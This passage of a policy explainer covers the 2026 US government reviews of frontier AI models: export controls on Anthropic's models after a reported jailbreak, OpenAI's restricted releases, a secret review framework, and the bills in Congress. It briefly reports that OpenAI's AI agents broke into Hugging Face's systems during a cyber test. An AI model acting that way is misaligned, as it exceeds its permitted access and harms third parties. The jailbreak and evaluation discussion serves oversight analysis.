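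On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2, the newest Mythos model, to verified security teams in the American public sector. It did so through AWS GovCloud, the government cloud service of Amazon, whose report had led to the shutdown. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says this was the first cloud region where approved customers could use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the separate American export rules for military technology. An Amazon manager said that US citizens operate the infrastructure.

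## The voluntary review order of 2 June and how releases were reviewed afterwards

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models before release. They were still working on it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised review in June and July. The White House completed the official version in August but did not publish it.

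### How section 3 of the order works

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, has four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests that measure how good AI models are at cyber tasks.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
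3. The company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, lead the work. The Commerce Department is only one of the bodies they must consult, although it imposed the controls on Anthropic and did much of the testing that summer.

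The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models are covered, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows a lot about how attackers work, so it is a reasonable judge of hacking ability. But because the tests are classified, a company may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

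The 30 days come before a model goes to selected partners, and the order sets no date for general release after that. If a company planned to give a new model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The company could then open the model to everyone on 2 October or keep it with its partners for months.

The tests also measure a model's abilities, not the strength of its safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so they would presumably get the same score without their safeguards. Amazon's report was about how well Fable 5's classifiers worked, which the tests don't measure. Officials could use their 30 days to attack a model's safeguards, but section 3 doesn't require them to.

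Companies do not have to take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick relied on export control law, so he did not breach the order. Anthropic could not have enforced the order against him in court, because section 5 gives nobody that right.

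### From an "FDA for AI" to a 30-day review

The order was originally more ambitious. In the spring, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing models. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let it test powerful models.

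Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the May draft of the order already ruled out such licensing. The White House still nearly didn't sign it. It had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for a ceremony in late May, but cancelled it after Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

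The text he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main change to the review was to cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, counts this as one of only two notable differences. Axios credited Sacks with keeping the order voluntary, but the May draft was already voluntary, so the late lobbying seems mainly to have shortened the review.

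The shorter period still mattered to companies. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so a 90-day review of Mythos Preview would have lasted longer than the gap between the two.

The first reactions were divided. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the order would stay voluntary and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

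### The order and the letter to Anthropic compared

Lutnick's letter of 12 June differed from the order on almost every point.

| | Executive order, 2 June | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Trigger | The model passes a classified threshold of cyber ability | Officials learned of a jailbreak, and Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models |
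| Timing | Before release, for up to 30 days | Three days after release, with immediate effect |
| Who decides | The NSA director sets the threshold. The company decides whether to take part and when to release the model | The commerce secretary, reportedly with Trump's personal authorisation |
| Way out | The company can decline the review or leave it | The company must get a licence or persuade the department to change or withdraw the controls |

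A finished framework probably would not have prevented the June dispute. The government already tested Anthropic's models before release, and Anthropic's side says officials knew Fable 5 was coming. Amazon reported its jailbreak two days after the launch. A month of official testing might have found the technique earlier, but outsiders keep attacking a model as long as it is available. Section 3 has no procedure for handling what they find after release.

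A framework might have helped more with the argument on 12 June. Officials and Anthropic would have started from shared test results, and perhaps people on both sides would already have worked together on the model. OpenAI's case went roughly that way two weeks later.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic switched off its models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In late June the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to start the release with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

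The source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing only about a third as much text. An official had told Axios earlier in June that other models did not meet the standard Mythos had set, but by the end of the month at least one did.

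OpenAI also reported that in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit chain by itself. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol fell short of "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks.

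OpenAI's limited release began on Friday 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced that some organisations could use Mythos 5 again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the first users. OpenAI wrote only that their participation had been "shared with the government", which could mean that officials just received a list. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government had approved the users, and Axios had described the request the same way the day before.

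OpenAI complied but objected, saying it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It called the limited release a short-term step towards general availability while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process". Altman told employees in a memo that he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

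He was right about the timing. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public would get all three versions of GPT-5.6 that Thursday, 13 days after the limited release had begun. CAISI had tested the model, and OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross were involved.

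Accounts differed on whether OpenAI had needed permission. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order's clause on mandatory licensing, but Lutnick had required a licence from Anthropic despite that clause.

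The official was probably right about the law, since nothing public suggests that the government formally ordered OpenAI to do anything. But the denial describes what happened poorly. OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked because officials asked for it, and lifted the restriction after they had tested the model. Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios's source. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government block Anthropic's Mythos model.

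The GPT-5.6 review also differed from the one described in the order. OpenAI said the official framework did not exist yet. The two White House offices that made the request had only consulting roles under section 3, as did the Commerce Department, whose testing centre examined the model. The review most resembled the order's process in giving a group of trusted partners the model first.

### The August framework

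The 60 days ran out on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official gave CBS News no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On Tuesday 4 August White House staff briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

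The White House decided not to publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. The order does not require publication, and it classifies the tests of cyber ability. Classification is a good reason to withhold the tests and perhaps the threshold, but not the procedure for submitting a model or choosing partners.

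Even the companies at the meeting could not take the document away, scan it or photograph it, so they were largely relying on memory, Axios reported in September. The administration had earlier shared a draft, and companies had sent back changes. But Semafor reported before the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details. They may have seen the draft but not the final version.

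Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who described a document they could not keep. The table compares their descriptions, as reported by Axios, with the executive order.

| Point | Executive order | August framework, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
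| Open models | No separate rule | Excluded, and the framework does not restrict them after release |
| Security during the review | Protection against leaks, insiders and theft of intellectual property | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Who is involved | The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
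| Trusted partners | The company and the government choose them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |

The biggest surprise is that the framework, as described, defines a new frontier model only in general terms. The order suggested there would be a measurable threshold, even if only people with security clearances could see it. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. The NSA may have set a classified threshold separately. If it has not, a company whose model is slightly weaker than the best ones has little to help it decide whether to submit the model.

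Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This should make the review more realistic, because an early version may lack the classifiers that the public version will have. It also leaves less time to correct problems, so if officials find a serious jailbreak in the third week, the company must fix it quickly or postpone the launch.

The framework excludes open models, which leaves out most of the leading Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer them to the US government, and anyone can download an open model once it is released. Officials had considered other measures, including the Entity List, which names foreign organisations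 that American companies need a licence to supply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more worried about a few companies dominating closed AI than about Chinese competition.

The secrecy also made it harder for other American companies to join. People told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the review. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced models were unlikely to be covered anyway. That does not help a small company whose next model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking. Nolan (2026) reported that critics also worried that Washington was quietly giving the largest companies a head start.

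Officials had told AI companies they would hold a public event in August to promote the framework. On 9 September a coalition from the left and right was calling on the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

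### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest case of a review after the framework was complete. On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the model's development and would add testing and security before any release, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's safety policy required these extra safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

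Later tests confirmed the concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. A user only had to open a file in the browser. In another test, Astra found several flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI therefore rated Astra "Critical", the first model to receive that rating from the company.

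OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. This resembles Anthropic's separation of Fable 5 from Mythos 5, but OpenAI did it within one model.

On 2 September Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the process productive and told Axios that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI began a phased release the next day (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

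Altman did not say how long officials had the model, which agencies tested it or whether they asked for changes, so it is impossible to tell how much the review contributed to the safeguards. OpenAI started the release 27 days after announcing the delay, which was enough time for a review of almost the full 30 days, but the government may have started earlier or had Astra for less time. OpenAI's long account of its preparations for the release does not mention the review.

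That omission makes it harder to judge what happened with other companies' models. The definition that unnamed sources described to Axios seems to cover the best closed models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, but a company could take part in a review without mentioning it in a launch announcement. Outsiders also have less information from the government, because officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

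The large companies also had other ways to give officials access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made testing agreements in May, and Anthropic had promised on 30 June to give the government early access to its most capable new models. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, a review of a new Google or Anthropic model might be much the same whether or not the company had formally joined.

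### Incidents, pledges and calls for a law

The framework covers models nearly ready for release, but some of the most serious incidents that summer happened earlier in development. During a cyber test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sources told Axios that the final version of the framework contained no process for publicly reporting such incidents. A review in the 30 days before a release to partners would also come too late to prevent them.

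In September, companies still did not know how to contact the government about a review or who would have access to their models, according to Axios's sources. Asked about the gaps, a White House official told Axios that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework into practice. Officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra by then, so the company had evidently found a way to reach them, but it had sent technical staff to Washington for GPT-5.6 and already knew the people involved.

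OpenAI wanted Congress to go further. Its head of global affairs asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). They would apply only to the few companies that build the most capable models and would include independent assessments and incident reporting rules. This is consistent with OpenAI's position in June, when it objected to the government limiting who could use a new model but not to testing. Mandatory rules could also protect OpenAI from being treated less favourably than a competitor that did not volunteer.

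The White House chose another voluntary agreement. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give their oversight staff enough authority, accept outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review their progress.

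The joint commitment covers controls inside the companies, so it fills some of the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. As Duball describes it, the commitment does not change the government's 30 days of access or how officials and companies select trusted partners. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding". He still opposed federal AI legislation. Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start".

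## The charge that Washington regulated AI ad hoc

In less than two months over the summer, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to hold back a new one, and completed a review process that it would not publish. Critics had been calling this approach "ad hoc" regulation since the weekend after Lutnick's first letter, meaning that officials decided one case at a time, under rules that nobody outside the government could read beforehand.

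Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made this charge in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a 14 June post on the Substack Out of Control. They had already opposed an "FDA for AI" when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called for one. They thought the June order might lead to something worse, and compared the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. A reader commented that companies can at least plan around a real FDA's approval process, whereas here the government had used only the power to recall a product.

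Thierer and Chilson worried most about the effect on other companies. They wrote that the government should not hang a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". They warned that if companies could not tell when or why officials would act, they would "slow-walk new models" and the public would get useful tools later. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, an excerpt from press coverage of the post, quotes both passages but leaves out their prediction that Anthropic would propose government licensing of new models once the export controls ended.

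There is little sign so far of the slowdown they feared. Anthropic released two more versions of Fable by November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did delay both models, but it delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to and Astra because its own safety policy required more testing. A company might not announce that it was delaying a model out of fear, so the evidence can't rule out such delays.

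No licensing regime has followed the controls. The August framework is voluntary, and so are the promises Anthropic published on 30 June. Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing came on 10 June, before there were any controls, so it was not a proposal to replace them.

### Twelve questions for Lutnick

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions to find out what rules the Commerce Department had applied. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to arrange a classified meeting if necessary. The department had still not officially explained the order, according to the Washington Post report *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

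The department does not appear to have published a written reply. The closest thing to one came on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, discussed the controls in response to questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, does not mention Anthropic. In it, he mainly asks for more money, including an increase in the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

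| What the four members asked | What officials have said publicly |
|---|---|
| 1. Which legal powers did the department use? | Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published, names two |
| 2. Did it follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technology? | Kessler said the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. Reports of his testimony do not mention public notice |
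| 3. What facts showed a military intelligence risk? | None. Kessler referred only to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model |
| 4. What tests supported the decision, and who ran them? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, but the government has not published any tests |
| 5. Did other models have the same abilities, and had the department tested them in the same way? | The government has published no comparison |
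| 6–7. When did officials first raise concerns, and did they ask Anthropic to act voluntarily? | Sacks said they asked and Amodei refused. Most other accounts come from unnamed officials |
| 8–10. What were the criteria and timetable for ending the controls, restoring access or granting a licence? | No criteria. Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls |
| 11. Who decides whether access can return? | No general answer, though Lutnick signed both letters that eased the controls |
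| 12. Would other developers get such letters, and would a public rule follow? | No other letter is known. Kessler expected public rules |

Officials may have said more in private, but five senators were still asking for the criteria in August, so any private answers had apparently not reached them.

Kessler also defended the controls more broadly, telling the committee that they were a step towards objective standards that the whole government would use to review frontier models, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. Asked whether the administration would set public rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." His answer supports part of the critics' case, because it implies that the standards did not yet exist in June. Officials finished the framework three weeks later, but it was not public, and BIS does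 not appear to have issued a rule since.

### How well the charge fits the record

The critics' strongest point is that there was no published standard. Nobody outside the government could have worked out on 11 June what would make a model too dangerous to export. Reddie points out that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so if that was the standard, no useful frontier model could meet it. If officials were instead judging models by some combination of hacking ability and weak safeguards, they have never described it. They had good reason to keep the details of their tests secret, but no good reason to withhold a general description of what they were testing for.

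The claim that the order came without notice needs more qualification. Frazier, writing for Cato, judged the order partly by two principles he links to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller: people should know the rules that apply to them and be able to adjust their conduct in advance. He acknowledged that some scholars had warned that the government might apply export controls to AI models, but he saw no sign that AI companies had planned for it.

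Anthropic had more warning than its competitors, because the dispute over the South Korean telecoms company had given it some reason to think controls were possible. But it could not have known that a jailbreak found after release would trigger them.

Lutnick gave a reason in his letter, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, but not the facts behind it. The public learned of the order from Anthropic and could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Keeping the jailbreak technique secret was sensible, since publishing it could have helped attackers. But officials could safely have named the agency that checked Amazon's finding and described the kind of harm they feared.

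The government did single out one company on 12 June. Frazier argued that if advanced hacking ability justified the controls, officials should have been preparing letters to other developers too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly objected that models with comparable abilities faced only voluntary testing, though it mistakenly called the controls an executive order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the hardest case for the government to explain. Anyone could buy it, and British testers had found a universal jailbreak for it, but the department imposed no controls.

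The administration can partly answer this charge. Epoch AI's figures put Mythos Preview several months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, so officials could reasonably have worried more about Anthropic's models. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, they asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were not concerned only with Anthropic. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it agreed to the restriction and had not yet launched its model. Officials say they tried asking Anthropic before ordering it.

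Kessler's testimony suggested that the same threat now applied to every developer. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools" it could use on companies that did not follow the route in the president's 2 June order, S&P Global reports. Treating all developers this way is more even-handed than acting against Anthropic alone, but it makes the review look much less voluntary.

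The last part of the charge is that Anthropic had no defined way to get the controls lifted. It could have applied to BIS for a licence, but only under a presumption of denial. Sacks said the company had to fix the jailbreak, which was a clear enough goal, but nobody published the test that a fix had to pass. Anthropic got the controls lifted through weeks of meetings between its specialists and senior officials. A start-up with 30 employees and no contacts in the Treasury would have found that much harder.

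### The case for the administration

The order looks more reasonable given the position officials were in on 12 June. Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic's models went offline, had told them that its researchers could get past the safeguards on a powerful hacking model already available to the public. Officials describe the controls as a last resort after hours of requests. Anthropic's side disputes this. If the officials are right, they had to either leave the model available over the weekend or use a power that took effect immediately.

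The government also had no law designed for the purpose. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, criticised the order, but his *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* helps to explain it. Without a legislative framework, he writes, the government can regulate AI companies effectively only through "ad hoc legal contortions". The executive order was ten days old, and agencies had not yet built the review it called for. Writing a public rule would have taken months, and anyone who had the jailbreak could have used it in the meantime.

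The government moved quickly once the talks began, as the Commerce Department's spokesman emphasised. Eighteen days is very little time for several agencies to test a complicated system and agree on a repair, though it is a long time for a customer to go without a product.

These points make a good case for doing something on 12 June. They make a weaker case for the worldwide licence requirement Lutnick imposed, which also covered Mythos 5, the model without the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, accepts that the technical evidence may have been sound. But his *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argues that good evidence is a reason to follow a proper process and doesn't replace one. The speed of the settlement also did little for customers while the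 controls were in force, because nobody could tell them on 13 June that the controls would last 18 days.

The administration was partly responsible for its lack of alternatives. Just Security points out that in January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, which included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' own attack tests on powerful models. The scheme could have given officials and developers an established way to discuss test results, though it would not have given Lutnick the power to suspend Fable 5.

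President Trump has also shown little interest in replacing the improvised approach. In September posts quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Officials could say in June that they had improvised because they had no choice, but by September Trump was defending personal discretion as the better system.

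### Critics who want different things

The critics want different remedies, partly because they object to different things. Frazier is mainly concerned with arbitrary power, and wants Congress to pass a law requiring officials to act openly, on evidence and within clear legal limits. Thierer and Chilson fear that the military and intelligence agencies are taking over AI policy, so they also want a statute, but one that puts civilian agencies in charge. They would oppose a law requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

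EFF bases its argument on free speech. It fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish in court that code is a form of speech. It accepts that AI's risks may eventually justify some limited regulation, as long as the rules are "rational and evenhanded". EFF would probably still object to a published rule that barred foreigners from using every powerful model, even though such a rule would resolve the complaint about favouritism.

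Just Security's essay on the order calls for a more stable regulatory system after what it describes as the administration's "ad hoc and wild swings". It also cites the scholar Alondra Nelson, who argued earlier in the year that the administration was rearranging AI regulation, not removing it. She said officials were already shaping the industry through trade restrictions, immigration controls and industrial policy. On that view, the June order looks like a harsher form of existing intervention rather than a sudden turn to regulation.

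The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that the problem is restricted access itself, whether a company or the government imposes it. Stimson accepts that Anthropic may have been right to hold Mythos back for a time. But it expects open models to catch up soon and wants the government to use the time until then to strengthen computer systems, especially by helping organisations repair flaws faster. It notes that the administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Better defences would reduce the harm from a jailbreak, but someone would still have to decide how to respond to the next one.

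Chatham House, a British think tank, was more worried about the effect abroad. It described a "shift towards ad hoc government control" and argued that cutting off foreign AI safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks. It wanted countries to build a shared body of evidence at a United Nations meeting on AI in July, and it wanted smaller powers to cooperate more closely. These steps might help America's allies prepare for another cutoff, but would give them little say in whether one happened.

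A few critics doubt that the government needed to act at all. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis calls the ban "irrelevant", arguing that officials had overstated the added danger from Mythos and had done nothing about the flawed commercial software that makes hacking possible. These critics would value a better procedure mainly because it might have led officials to leave Fable 5 alone.

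### What could replace the letter

Rasser, who has the most detailed proposal, wants Congress to create an independent agency, built around CAISI, with legal power to act on what it finds. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, and outside experts would check the results. If a serious warning arrived later, the agency would have 72 hours to test the specific claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to explain its decision in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and the company could challenge the order in court.

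The agency would match its response to the danger:

| Problem | Rasser's proposed response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate extra help for people who want to misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
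| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies |

On the public evidence, Amazon found a narrow jailbreak, so Anthropic would have had to repair Fable 5 while customers kept using it. An official who thought the technique exposed much more of Mythos would have chosen a stronger response. The two sides could still have disagreed, but the agency would have had to say which kind of problem it thought this was and let outsiders test its reasoning.

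Rasser's process would not necessarily have been faster. An agency that finished its emergency review on 15 June could have published its decision as late as about mid-July, two weeks after Lutnick withdrew the controls. Customers would gain mainly from the narrower restrictions and knowing the deadline.

Many people doubt that such an agency could stay independent of the AI companies or the president. Rasser would give its leaders fixed terms, fund it from taxes instead of industry fees, and make it publish unclassified findings. He also argues that the existing system is worse, because one chief executive's private warning to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown. Officials say the NSA checked the warning first, so his account somewhat overstates Amazon's influence.

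A shortage of money and staff may be a bigger obstacle. CAISI has about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. Rasser thinks a 72-hour review is still realistic because CAISI would already know the model from earlier tests, and it has completed more than 40 evaluations.

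The Commerce Department could take a smaller step by itself, such as publishing a temporary control category with technical thresholds, as lawyers at Mayer Brown have suggested. This would address the complaints about secrecy and favouritism much sooner than a new agency could. But it would not create a way to appeal or settle whether export control law covers access to a model. A threshold based on ability would also do little to address cases where someone breaks a model's safeguards after release.

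Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, would leave the decision to the companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters in September. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, also wanted the industry to lead, but thought Congress could turn some of the industry's rules into law, with consequences for companies that broke them. Self-regulation would have kept Fable 5 online in June, and if Anthropic's retest is right, that would have done little harm. But a company can be wrong about its own model. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about how serious the jailbreak was, and under Johnson's approach Anthropic's view would have prevailed.

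Froman wrote in June that one issue seemed settled, namely that the government, not companies, would decide whether a model was too dangerous. Johnson's remarks, and the White House's insistence in July that release decisions rest with companies, show that the issue was not settled even within Trump's own party.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress began work on several bills. The Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act is the most closely related to Lutnick's letter. It is meant to strengthen controls on advanced technology and speed up licence reviews. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in June, and Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced it in the Senate. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) lists uncertainty about is-informed letters among the reasons for the bill.

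On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At present a commerce secretary could reorganise the centre or change its job without asking Congress.

Obernolte's larger bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Its cosponsors include Franklin, who also signed the June letter, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would set stricter requirements for larger developers, including independent audits, risk management plans and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has reduced its support among some Democrats and AI safety advocates.

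According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Amazon's finding, as publicly described, would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

In another way, the section would give the secretary more power than he used in June. He could restrict a model's development and internal use, as well as its release, without having to show that anything had been exported. Trahan said her bill would keep responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Lutnick's June letter also came from the Commerce Department, so the requirement for written findings would matter more than the choice of department.

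Other members proposed different powers. Lieu, who also signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI, including for the risk that people lose control of it. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it".

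None of these bills moved quickly. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, to which he wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

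The Senate was no closer. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but they had not released it and he was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Trump's opposition gave Republicans another reason to wait.

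No general law on frontier AI appears to have passed by early December. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

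## Anthropic's warnings about AI and its part in the dispute

Amodei had asked for a law on dangerous AI models before the dispute began. On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter took two Anthropic models offline, he published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block the release of dangerous models.

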